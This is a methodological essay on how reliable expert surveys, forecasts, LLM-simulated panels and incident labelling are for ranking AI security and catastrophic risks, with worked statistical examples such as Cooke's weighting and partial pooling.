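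Three risks tie for first place, and the fifth is only 0.05 points behind. The estimates of catastrophic harm are further apart. Most of their intervals overlap, but that does not prove the risks are equal. Dangerous capabilities lead competitive dynamics by 4.9 percentage points. If the two estimates are treated as independent, a rough interval for this gap is about −2 to 12 points, which includes zero. The same calculation puts dangerous capabilities 2 to 15 points ahead of false information. These estimates therefore separate some of the leading risks, but they don't show which is first.

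These intervals cover only sampling error, not mistakes that the experts share.

Saeri and colleagues give no figures in their article for how far answers moved between rounds, but others could calculate this from their published data. The movement would show how much the experts influenced each other, but not whether they got closer to the truth. Discussion can correct a misread definition or bring up a fact that some members had missed, but it can also spread a mistake. If the rounds halved the standard deviation of the individual errors and left the shared error unchanged, r in the example above would rise from 0.3 to 0.63. The panel would appear much more certain, but its average would be hardly any more accurate.

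### Limits that the authors acknowledge

Saeri and colleagues point out that their respondents are specialists in AI risk with no record of accurate forecasting. Experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than those who don't, and each person rated only the areas they work on, where their concern may be greatest. This affects the order as well as the scores, because a different group of specialists judged each risk. If environmental specialists are more alarmed about their subject than privacy specialists are about theirs, environmental harm will rank higher for that reason alone.

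The categories also overlap. If an AI system helps someone make a biological weapon, the case fits both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", two of the three risks that tie for first place. Experts who had the same scenario in mind could have raised both scores.

The severity scale may also favour some risks. Saeri and colleagues think its thresholds are easier to picture for security-related harms than for gradual social and economic change. An expert can imagine a cyberattack that costs $100 billion, but has no obvious way to decide when a loss of trust in institutions becomes catastrophic. The thresholds were also partly a matter of judgment. After testing the survey on six people, the researchers raised the minimum financial loss for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion. They acknowledge that small changes like this could move individual risks above or below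 the 10% chance of catastrophe they use as a reference point.

Another question in the same survey, about concern instead of severity, produced a different ranking. All 272 experts saw the full list and picked up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. Competitive dynamics, which tied for first place on severity, was not in the top five. Overreliance on AI was 8th on concern but 20th on severity. Part of the difference arises because all the experts answered the question about concern, while only specialists rated severity.

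### Where shared errors come from

Recruitment is one source of bias. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people, drawn from a list of conference attendees, published authors and professional contacts, and from colleagues nominated by participants. Of these, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other participants came through a public sign-up form and professional networks, so the response rate for those invitations is unknown. Most of the experts (79%) were from Europe or North America. Universities and other research organisations employed 69% of those who named their type of employer, though MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* also mentions staff from banks, large companies and government AI safety institutes.

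The OWASP panelists are more likely to have overlapping information, since the project recruited through its own newsletter. Recruiting more people from the same newsletter would mostly add people with similar information.

Another source of error is anchoring, people's tendency to keep their answers close to a number or ranking they have just seen. Last year's list is a likely anchor for this year's vote, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that practitioners put prompt injection first for the third year in a row. Anchoring would produce that result, but so would prompt injection remaining the most serious risk. The old list did not determine the whole ranking, because Persistent Memory Poisoning came fourth in the 2026 vote without having been on it. Organisers could measure the effect of anchoring by showing the previous ranking to a random half of the panel and comparing the results.

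News can also shift a whole panel's forecasts at once. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, after a year that included the release of GPT-4. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In the previous year's survey the date was 2060, and it had moved by only one year in the six years before that. Forecasts for 32 specific tasks shifted by an average of one year between the two latest surveys.

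The researchers may well have been right to bring their forecasts forward in response to new evidence. But dramatic news is a problem for a ranking because it draws attention to one risk and not to others. If a major supply-chain attack makes headlines the week before a survey, most respondents will have it in mind when they rate the risks.

### How wording changes the answer

Question wording is the easiest source of shared error to test, because researchers can give different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. Surveys of AI researchers have repeatedly done this with forecasts. Some respondents answer a fixed-probability question, such as "In what year will the chance of this happening reach 50%?" Others answer a fixed-year question, such as "What is the chance of this happening within 20 years?" Someone with consistent beliefs would give compatible answers to both.

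*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) found that wording affected the answers to all its prediction questions. A later survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), found that the fixed-probability version of its questions produced timelines 57% shorter than the fixed-year version. That analysis also included respondents' demographic characteristics, but only the wording significantly predicted their answers. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the fixed-probability group expected machines to surpass people at every task in 17 years, and the fixed-year group expected it in 34.

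Since 1,714 people answered that question, a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Surveying more people would only make the two inconsistent estimates more precise. The researchers do not know which wording is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. Grace and colleagues also warn that a larger sample does not mean greater agreement. The interval around their 2023 average is narrower than the 2022 interval because more people took part, not because opinions converged.

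Another comparison in the survey produced an even larger gap. The date for a 50% chance was 2047 when the question was about automating all tasks, and 2116 when it was about automating all occupations. An occupation is arguably just a set of tasks, so the answers should be close. This comparison is less clean than the one between 17 and 34 years because the questions also differed in other ways. Respondents asked about occupations had first considered four specific jobs, which may have changed how they thought about the problem.

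Wording can even lead a panel to rate part of a risk as more likely than the whole. Grace and colleagues asked one group for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5%. They asked another group for the probability that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI systems, and the median was 10%. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. A specific cause may be easier to imagine. In a list of security risks, a narrow and vivid entry might likewise outrank the broader category that contains it.

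In the most extreme example that Grace and colleagues cite, an experiment with college graduates, estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other rare events as examples. Experts may be less easily swayed by such examples. Some wording changes also have no visible effect. When Grace and colleagues added an example about bias to their definition of AI safety research, support for giving it higher priority did not change significantly.

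The OWASP survey used the word "importance", which respondents could interpret as how often a risk occurs, how much damage it does, or how poorly companies defend against it. Grace and colleagues describe a similar problem with their question about which AI scenarios deserve concern. A scenario could have scored highly because it seemed likely, disastrous, or both, and the answers do not show which. A reader of the Delphi study raised a related point in a comment on its announcement, *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026). He asked how much the probabilities would change if the questions covered all causes of harm and not only AI. If they barely changed, the experts might be describing dangers that would exist without AI.

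### When the answers can be checked

Forecasts of AI progress give researchers a rare chance to check a panel's judgements against what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies the accuracy of predictions, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, as well as superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the results of a survey the institute ran in late 2025. The median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

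The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that its median expert appeared to be substantially underestimating progress. A reader pointed out in the comments that this result is weak because the score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. The reader added that earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them, so the advance was smaller than it appears from the individual scores.

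In a September 2025 paper, the institute found that specialists and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks. A larger panel cannot fix this kind of error, because most members were wrong in the same direction. Some forecasters did not make the error. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, but the median does not reflect these minority views.

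Agreement between different groups is also weak evidence of accuracy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts, superforecasters and the public predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. Their median forecasts were 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours respectively. All three groups could have started from the record at the time, 1.5 hours, and roughly doubled it. They were much further apart on the year AI would manage eight-hour tasks, with medians of 2030, 2028 and 2037.

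Unlike benchmark forecasts, a vote on security risks has no eventual result to check it against. Lambros and Wilson say that even their incident data cannot prove the OWASP experts right. The forecasting evidence therefore shows that AI experts can share large errors, but not how large the errors in the OWASP vote are or which risks they push up the ranking.

### If the list is meant to record an opinion

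One reply is that a priority list does not have to predict anything. A professional community may legitimately want to record what its members consider most urgent so that they can work on the same problems. OWASP calls its list "community-driven". Peter Slattery, a co-author of the Delphi study, told MIT Sloan that a key aim was to work out "who needs to do what differently", and how to coordinate it. Saeri and colleagues describe their probabilities as a summary of expert belief, not measured frequencies.

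Panel size matters more if the goal is to record opinion. The "true value" in the formula is then the average opinion of the community, so a belief that the whole community shares is part of what the survey is meant to measure. In a random sample of members, r would be close to zero, and 272 respondents would count as about 272 independent ones.

In that case, the panel's representativeness matters most. Suppose opinions in the community have a standard deviation of 1 point, and people who volunteer for surveys rate a risk 0.3 points higher than the community does. The average of 272 volunteers would typically be off by about 0.31 points, while the average of a random sample of only 29 community members would typically be off by 0.19. To judge representativeness, readers need to know whom the organisers wanted to represent, how many people they invited and how those who answered differ from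 those who did not. Saeri and colleagues report a 20% response rate for the invitations they could track, and Grace and colleagues report 15%. No response rate can be calculated for an open newsletter link, because nobody knows how many suitable people saw it.

The reply is a good defence of holding a vote, but it limits what the result can mean. OWASP also describes its document as a guide to "the most critical security risks", which is a claim about danger rather than opinion. A company can use a representative vote to learn what its peers worry about even if the voters are mistaken, but it needs the voters to be right when it is deciding which defence to pay for.

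## What makes the judgments of a small panel more reliable?

Recruiting more people is slow and does not correct the mistakes they share. An organiser with 29 respondents can often improve reliability more by asking better questions, letting respondents exchange evidence, or combining their answers differently.

### Asking for quantities instead of importance

If one OWASP respondent read "importance" as frequency and another read it as damage, the average of their ratings measures neither.

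A precise question states the event, who it could happen to, the period and the unit. For example: "Of 1,000 companies with a customer-facing LLM application, how many will lose confidential data through it in the next 12 months?" A second question can ask what a typical case would cost. Suppose a panel expects 20 cases of risk A at $200,000 each, and 2 cases of risk B at $5 million each:

risk A: 20 × $200,000 = $4 million

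risk B: 2 × $5 million = $10 million

Risk B ranks above Risk A even though A is ten times as common. If the panel had rated importance instead, either risk could have come first, and readers would not know why. Organisers who prefer a five-point scale can attach a range to each level, as Saeri and colleagues did with deaths and financial losses.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed procedure for asking experts about cyberattacks. The experts imagine an AI model of a stated ability and estimate, for instance, the probability that a criminal group with full access to it could develop a certain type of malware. The model's ability is described by the hardest test task it can solve more than nine times in ten. Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the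 true value lies within the range. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence.

Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. If a panel predicts a tenfold increase in damage and annual losses stay flat, something in its reasoning was wrong. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. In a small test with only one reviewer, Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, before sending all twelve to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three false ones, which he could not have done if the twelve risks had only been labelled "high".

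Splitting a question into parts makes each part easier to answer, but Murray and colleagues warn that experts may imagine different attacks when they estimate the parts, so the combined result may not describe any real attack. Precise wording also does not always prevent misunderstanding. In an earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) excluded the answers of two experts who had misread the question.

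### Comparing risks with each other

On a five-point scale, some respondents give nearly every risk a 5 and others rarely go above 3. Comparison tasks avoid this problem because respondents choose between risks instead of scoring them. They also prevent the large groups of ties that five-point ratings produce.

In a paired comparison, respondents see two risks and pick the more serious one. If all 29 members of a panel judge the same pair, at least 21 must choose the same risk for the result to be significant at the 5% level. A list of 20 risks has 190 pairs, which would be too many for most volunteers to judge.

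Best-worst scaling needs fewer questions. Respondents see a few risks at a time and pick the most and the least serious. Suppose someone sees Prompt Injection, Supply Chain, Data and Model Poisoning, and Misinformation, and picks Prompt Injection as the most serious and Misinformation as the least. Those two choices settle the order of five of the six pairs, leaving open only whether Supply Chain is more serious than Data and Model Poisoning. With 20 risks, 15 sets of four are enough to show each risk three times.

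The simplest score subtracts the "least serious" choices from the "most serious" choices and divides by the number of times the risk appeared. With 29 respondents and three appearances each, every risk appears 87 times. The choices in this table are invented:

| Risk | Most serious | Least serious | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | (40 − 10) / 87 = 0.34 |
| B | 30 | 12 | (30 − 12) / 87 = 0.21 |
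| C | 12 | 35 | (12 − 35) / 87 = −0.26 |

A statistical model can also estimate preferences between pairs of risks that few people compared directly. The Bradley-Terry model gives each risk a strength, and the probability that a respondent chooses A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of A's and B's strengths. If two-thirds of respondents choose A over B and two-thirds choose B over C, A is twice as strong as B and four times as strong as C. The model therefore predicts that 80% would choose A over C.

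Murray and colleagues used a similar approach to order hacking tasks by difficulty. A language model repeatedly picked the easiest remaining task, and in a separate run the hardest. They combined the two resulting rankings with a third based on direct difficulty scores, and the combined ranking correlated highly with experts' rankings. This supports the procedure as a whole, but doesn't show how much the comparisons contributed.

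Comparisons have limits too. "More serious" is as vague as "important" unless the organisers define it. The results are purely relative, so one risk in a list of 20 trivial ones would still rank first. And the 87 appearances come from only 29 people, so the bootstrap for rank intervals should resample respondents, not individual choices.

### Discussing the evidence before the final answer

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a version of the Delphi method. Experts first study the evidence and answer alone. They then see each other's answers and discuss them, usually with a facilitator. Finally, each expert gives a second estimate in private, and the organisers average the second estimates. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, so experts do not have to reach a consensus.

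Murray and colleagues cite earlier research in which the discussion improved accuracy. The independent first estimates matter because discussion can also spread mistakes.

The pilot shows how fragile a small panel's result can be. The organisers invited twenty experts to a two-hour online workshop. Nine attended and two left after the first hour, so only seven answered every question. The organisers split the attendees into two groups because people in groups of more than five tend to contribute less fully. For each of five hacking tasks, the experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to develop working malware with the help of an AI model that could solve the task. The baseline was a 25% chance without AI. The experts had 7.5 minutes to make each estimate, 5 to discuss it and 2.5 to revise it.

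*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that two groups using the same materials and following the same steps reached final estimates that differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. Chance could explain much of this difference. If individual estimates had a standard deviation of 20 points, the averages of two groups of four would typically differ by about 11 points.

An organiser with 29 respondents could test the panel's reliability by splitting them into six groups of about five and comparing the groups' rankings. If several groups put the same risk first without conferring, the result is at least repeatable.

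### Nine experts on a ransomware attack

In December 2025, a larger study used the same protocol over a longer period. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The scenario was a criminal group that breaks into a small company through its public-facing software, steals its data, encrypts its systems and demands payment. The experts' estimates fed into a formula for annual damage:

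annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack

The researchers split the probability of success into the steps of an attack, which brought the total to ten factors. Experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had AI models at each of five levels of ability. Each expert therefore made about 50 estimates per round, giving a best guess, a range and a confidence level for each. Experts worked alone in both rounds, with an online discussion led by superforecasters in between.

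The experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. The spread for quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable, while the spread for probabilities stayed about the same.

One explanation from Murray and colleagues is that probabilities cannot exceed 100%, so if a step succeeds 40% of the time without AI, no expert can predict more than a 2.5-fold increase. Estimates of the number of attackers have no such limit, so one expert can predict twice as many and another fifty times as many. Murray and colleagues also think some of the spread reflects real uncertainty about what an AI that solves hard test tasks could do in practice. Poor data probably also contributes, because criminals do not publish how many attacks they attempt.

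The narrower spread for probabilities is weak evidence that experts understand them better. An estimate of 99% is only about twice an estimate of 50%, but it implies that an attack step fails once in 100 attempts rather than once in two.

Disagreements about quantities also grow when the quantities are multiplied together. If one expert's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each twice another's, the first expert's estimate of annual damage is eight times as high. In the combined results, a few very high values pulled the average above the middle half of the estimates.

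Experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from the group's average should usually give a wide range, so Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between the width of each expert's range and the estimate's distance from that average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Murray and colleagues caution that the whole group could be wrong, so this measures consistency rather than accuracy.

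Some answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. An automatic check could flag such answers for the expert to confirm.

### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Averages usually give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their field. The experts don't know the answers to these questions, but the organisers do or will later.

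For each question, experts give three numbers that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

Suppose three experts answer 20 questions, each with possible answers from 0 to 100. All three give 50 as their middle number, but their ranges differ in width.

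| Expert | Range | True answers in each bin | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | – | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 | – | – | – |
| A | 20–80 | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 56% |
| B | 30–70 | 3, 7, 8, 2 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 44% |
| C | 45–55 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 1.76 | 0.0002 | under 0.1% |

The calibration score tests whether the bins fill up as they should. It starts with a measure of mismatch:

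mismatch = 2 × number of questions × sum of [actual share × ln(actual share / expected share)]

For expert A, only the first two bins differ from the expected shares:

2 × 20 × [0.10 × ln(0.10 / 0.05) + 0.40 × ln(0.40 / 0.45)] ≈ 0.89

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. Using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, A's score is 0.83. C's score is close to zero because half of the true answers fell outside C's ranges, when only one in ten should have.

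The information score rewards narrow ranges. It compares the expert's answers with spreading the probability evenly over all values from 0 to 100, which would score zero:

information = sum of [expected share × ln(expected share / bin's share of the full range)]

Expert A's bins cover 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of the range:

2 × [0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.20) + 0.45 × ln(0.45 / 0.30)] ≈ 0.23

Each expert's weight is the product of their calibration and informativeness scores, scaled so that all the weights add up to 100%. Expert C is almost eight times as informative as Expert A, but A's calibration score is about 6,000 times C's, so confidence cannot make up for poor calibration. The full method also drops experts whose calibration scores fall below a threshold, chosen to give the combined panel its best score on the test questions.

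More test questions allow a better estimate of each expert's skill, according to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), but related questions add less information than independent ones. If ten questions concern the same market and it crashes, even a good expert will miss many of them. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, estimated that in three social-science studies, 18 to 21 test questions provided as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

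That can change which expert gets the most weight. If the 20 questions in the example counted as only 12, A's calibration would rise to 0.91 and B's to 0.50. The weights would then be about 42% for A and 56% for B, even though their answers stayed the same.

### Does performance weighting work on new questions?

Weighting experts by their performance usually beats weighting them equally on the questions used to set the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that it did so in 44 of 45 early studies, but that success was measured by the same product of scores used to choose the weights.

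Cross-validation is a harder test, in which researchers use some of the questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to check the result. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this for 33 studies, using 80% of the questions to set the weights. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of them. If the methods were equally good, a result at least this strong would occur about one time in 1,000.

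It scored higher overall because its ranges were narrower. On the held-out questions, its calibration score was only about 75% of the equal-weight score, but it was about twice as informative, so the product of calibration and informativeness was higher. Someone who wants ranges that reliably contain the truth might still prefer equal weights.

A ranking depends more on best guesses. Colson and Cooke report that, in an earlier cross-validation study of 75 million predictions, performance weighting gave the closer median of the two methods 74% of the time. This evidence favours performance weighting, but it is much weaker than 75 million suggests because the predictions reuse questions from only 62 studies.

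Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether performance weighting works on new questions. He removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Other researchers later applied the same test to larger sets of studies and found a significant advantage in one analysis but not in the next.

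Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against his method. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. If ten tosses produce five heads and five tails, the experts deserve equal weight. But removing one tail makes the first expert look four times as good as the second, so the panel gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%. Removing a head instead favours the second expert in the same way.

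The bias is real, but Clemen's test did expose instability. Cooke writes that removing one of 10 test questions can change the weighted panel's calibration score by a factor of two or three. Using 80% of 10 questions to set the weights leaves only two for testing them. Results also vary between studies, and in one of the 33, equal weighting did better at every split. Because Cooke developed the method and co-wrote its main defence, an independent test on questions whose answers become known only later would be more convincing than another analysis of the same data.

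### What could serve as test questions in AI security?

The method has already reached a neighbouring field. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, lists a 2012 application to information security risks. For LLM applications, organisers could ask for ranges on questions such as these:

- How many security advisories about LLM software will GitHub publish in the next three months?
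- In a company's unpublished tests, what percentage of prompt injection attempts succeeded?
- What percentage of incidents in an unpublished gold set involve compromised suppliers?
- What will the next model from a named developer score on a particular security test?

Each question has a definite answer that respondents cannot look up, but none measures the harm that companies suffer. Someone who predicts advisory counts well may know more about disclosure habits than about danger. Drawing the questions from a mix of sources would help, and would also make them less closely related.

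Heavy weighting could leave OWASP with a ranking by one or two people, which might be hard to present as the view of a community. In 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the best weighted combination had the same score as the best single expert, as happens when that expert receives all the weight. OWASP could still publish the weighted result beside the ordinary vote and look closely at any risk whose position changed.

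### Correcting averages that rest on few ratings

Partial pooling pulls each risk's average towards the average of all risks, most strongly where there are few ratings. It reduces the sampling error that puts thinly rated items at the top and bottom of a list:

pooled average = w × risk's own average + (1 − w) × overall average

w = variance of the true averages / (variance of the true averages + variance of ratings / number of ratings)

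The top-ranked area in O'Brien and colleagues' survey had three importance ratings, all of them 5. If the overall average is 4.0, individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, and the areas' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.4, then w, the weight given to the area's own average, is 0.16 / (0.16 + 1/3), or 0.32, and the pooled average is 4.32. An area with 16 ratings and an average of 4.6 would have a w of 0.72 and a pooled average of 4.43, so it would rank above the area with three ratings.

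Under these assumptions, pooling reduces the typical error of a three-rating average from 0.58 to 0.33. With 29 ratings, the error only falls from 0.19 to 0.17. If every respondent rates every risk, w is the same for every risk, so pooling leaves the order unchanged. Pooling would therefore help the OWASP vote only if many respondents skipped some candidates.

The basic formula assumes that ratings are missing for reasons unrelated to the risk. If only a few specialists understand a serious new attack, pooling will pull its score down towards the average. A fuller model can also estimate how strict each respondent is, which matters when different people rate different risks. This requires enough overlap between their ratings to distinguish low scores given by a strict respondent from low scores that reflect a minor risk.

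### Replacing the experts with language models

Delphi studies can take months, so researchers have begun to simulate them. Lorenz and Fritz had a language model play five security experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. The simulated experts gave estimates with reasons, read a summary of each other's arguments and revised their answers. The researchers tested one panel built on GPT-5.1 and another on Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025.

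In the first test, the researchers hid an AI system's published score on a security benchmark and asked panels to estimate it from other systems' scores. Across three benchmarks, the correlation between estimates and true scores was 0.87 to 0.95. On one benchmark, the correlation fell to around zero when the researchers removed all names and descriptions, which shows that the panels were using what they knew about the systems.

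On another benchmark, it was still about 0.82 without names, and taking the average score for each type of task achieved 0.79. Much of the pattern was therefore visible in the table of scores. Estimating a missing score is also easier than estimating a risk. In one example, a simulated expert placed GPT-4o between a stronger and a weaker model whose scores it could see, but nobody has true values for the risks ranked on either side of prompt injection.

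The second test repeated the questions from the pilot with two human groups. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first group's by 5.0 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 4.1's differed by 12.8. The two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1 must have differed from the second group by at least 11.6. GPT-5.1 agreed with one small group, and nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The comparison also covers only five questions.

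Simulated experts add little if they all make the same mistakes. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five different experts with five copies of a generic superforecaster, the average estimates moved by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.1. They conclude that the Delphi process matters more than the roles, but a simpler explanation is that the same model was answering each time. Murray and colleagues also tried simulated experts in the December 2025 study and found that a second round did not significantly change the quality of the estimates.

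If the errors of simulated experts had a correlation of 0.9, a figure chosen only for illustration, a panel of five or fifty would be about as informative as 1.1 independent experts. Close agreement between them would then be weak evidence of accuracy. Using models from different companies helps only where their errors differ. On one of the five pilot questions, both models estimated 51–61%, while the human groups estimated 30–39%. The human experts had noted that the task was easier than its recorded solving time suggested, and both models may have relied on that time.

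The simulated experts in the December study, all played by Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared less favourably with humans. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the resulting increase in total risk was sometimes less than a tenth of the human figure. They also disagreed with each other less than the humans did. In some cases they predicted that a more capable AI would help attackers less, contrary to their instructions.

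Test questions could identify weak models in a mixed panel. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's weighting to groups of language models and finds the clearest benefit when some of them are unreliable. Simple averaging does about as well when all the models are strong, and weighting cannot correct an error that every model makes.

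Language models are more useful for preparing a human survey than for replacing it. An organiser can run the same questionnaire through a model hundreds of times with small changes in wording or evidence, which would be too much to ask of volunteers. If replacing "importance" with "expected damage" changes the order of the simulated answers, the organiser should settle on one meaning before surveying 29 people.

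## How consistently are AI incidents labelled, and how can consistency be improved?

Careful labellers often put the same incident report in different categories. In recent studies of AI incidents, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.41 to 0.97, depending on what the labellers had to decide, how detailed their instructions were and whom the researchers compared.

Labels can vary between people, between language models, and between runs of the same model. They also change with the wording of the prompt, and some incidents fit several categories. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another. For example, running a model three times evens out random variation, but it doesn't settle which of two overlapping categories is right.

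### Disagreement between people

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, built a tool that uses a language model to count incidents of a narrowly defined kind. The model checks whether each incident involved the right subject, such as an autonomous vehicle, and the right harm, such as an injury. It labels each criterion true, false or indeterminate, and an incident is a full match only if both are true.

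To check the tool, three people labelled a sample of incidents for a question about autonomous vehicles, and four did the same for a question about chatbots. The researchers compared each person's labels with those of every other person who answered the same question, and with those from a single run of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024.

| Decision | Average kappa between people | Average kappa between the model and a person |
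|---|---|---|
| Vehicles: right subject | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Vehicles: right harm | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Vehicles: full match | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbots: right subject | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Chatbots: right harm | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Chatbots: full match | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On both topics, people agreed more about the harm than about whether the incident involved the right subject. The scope of a category can therefore be harder to apply than its central idea.

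The model's full-match labels agreed with people's labels more than people's labels agreed with each other, but this is weak evidence that the model's labels are as good as a person's. There were few pairs of people to compare, since three people form three pairs and four form six. One person's full-match labels for chatbots matched the model's perfectly, and Mengesha and colleagues suspect that the model's labels may have leaked to that person. If the model's average agreement of 0.81 includes this pair, removing the pair would lower the average to about 0.75. Mengesha and colleagues call the exercise a sanity check and say that a stronger test would need at least five people per topic, a second model and a second run.

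Experience also affects labels. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), three of the authors used their new taxonomy of AI security incidents to describe five cases. They disagreed most about the type of harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third.

Three coders labelled five incidents with open-ended answers, so Bieringer and colleagues measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tags two coders share by the number of different tags they used between them. If two coders give four tags each and have three in common, they used five different tags and the index is 3/5, or 0.60. The three coders averaged 0.71, ranging from 0.65 to 0.78 across the incidents. ChatGPT's overlap with them was about 0.55, and Bieringer and colleagues concluded that language models should only support human labellers.

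### Different models, runs and prompts

Different language models also label the same text differently. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) had six models label real ChatGPT conversations using the same short definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. The task was content moderation, but like incident analysis, it requires matching a text to a written category.

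Each of the other five models disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on about 2 to 66 of every 1,000 conversations, depending on the model and the category. These rates look low because most conversations are harmless and easy to label. For example, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing content in 47 of 1,000 conversations. If only 10 in 1,000 really contained harassment, one model could easily count several times as many cases as the other.

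A language model can label the same incident differently from one run to the next because it chooses its words partly at random. To account for this, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o classify each of 869 incidents three times in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* and kept only the categories that appeared at least twice. Mengesha and colleagues ran their model once, as did Berlin and Swanda, so neither study shows how stable its labels are across runs.

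Berlin and Swanda argue that a model's variation between runs cannot exceed the differences between models, which they did measure. This is true of two models' average variation, but not necessarily of each model's. Suppose one model answers "yes" to a borderline case in 40% of runs and another always answers "no". Two runs of the first model will differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), while the two models will differ 40% of the time.

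A new prompt can change the labels even more. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, used GPT-5 to classify 1,256 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mostly from news reports. The labels included whether an incident happened at work and which job tasks the AI system was performing, such as drafting legal documents.

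For each label, two researchers judged the same 100 incidents separately and then settled their differences. Agreement (kappa) between the model and their agreed answers was 0.66 for the workplace label and 0.76 for the task label. The researchers then revised the prompts to address the main causes of error. For instance, the model had been choosing plausible tasks from the wrong industry, so the new prompt required both the task and the industry to match. With the revised prompts, which were used for the final analysis, kappa rose to 0.85 for the workplace label and 0.97 for the task label.

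The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because the researchers tested the revised prompts on the same 100 incidents they had used to decide what to fix. A prompt can work well on those incidents and still fail on new ones. Testing on another 100 incidents would have been fairer.

Berlin and Swanda also tested how much labels change when the definition changes but the model stays the same. They had GPT-5.4 label 392 test conversations using six definitions of each category. For non-violent crime, 21% to 59% of the conversations were labelled differently, depending on which two definitions were compared. For hate speech, which has clearer boundaries, the labels differed in at most 2% of conversations.

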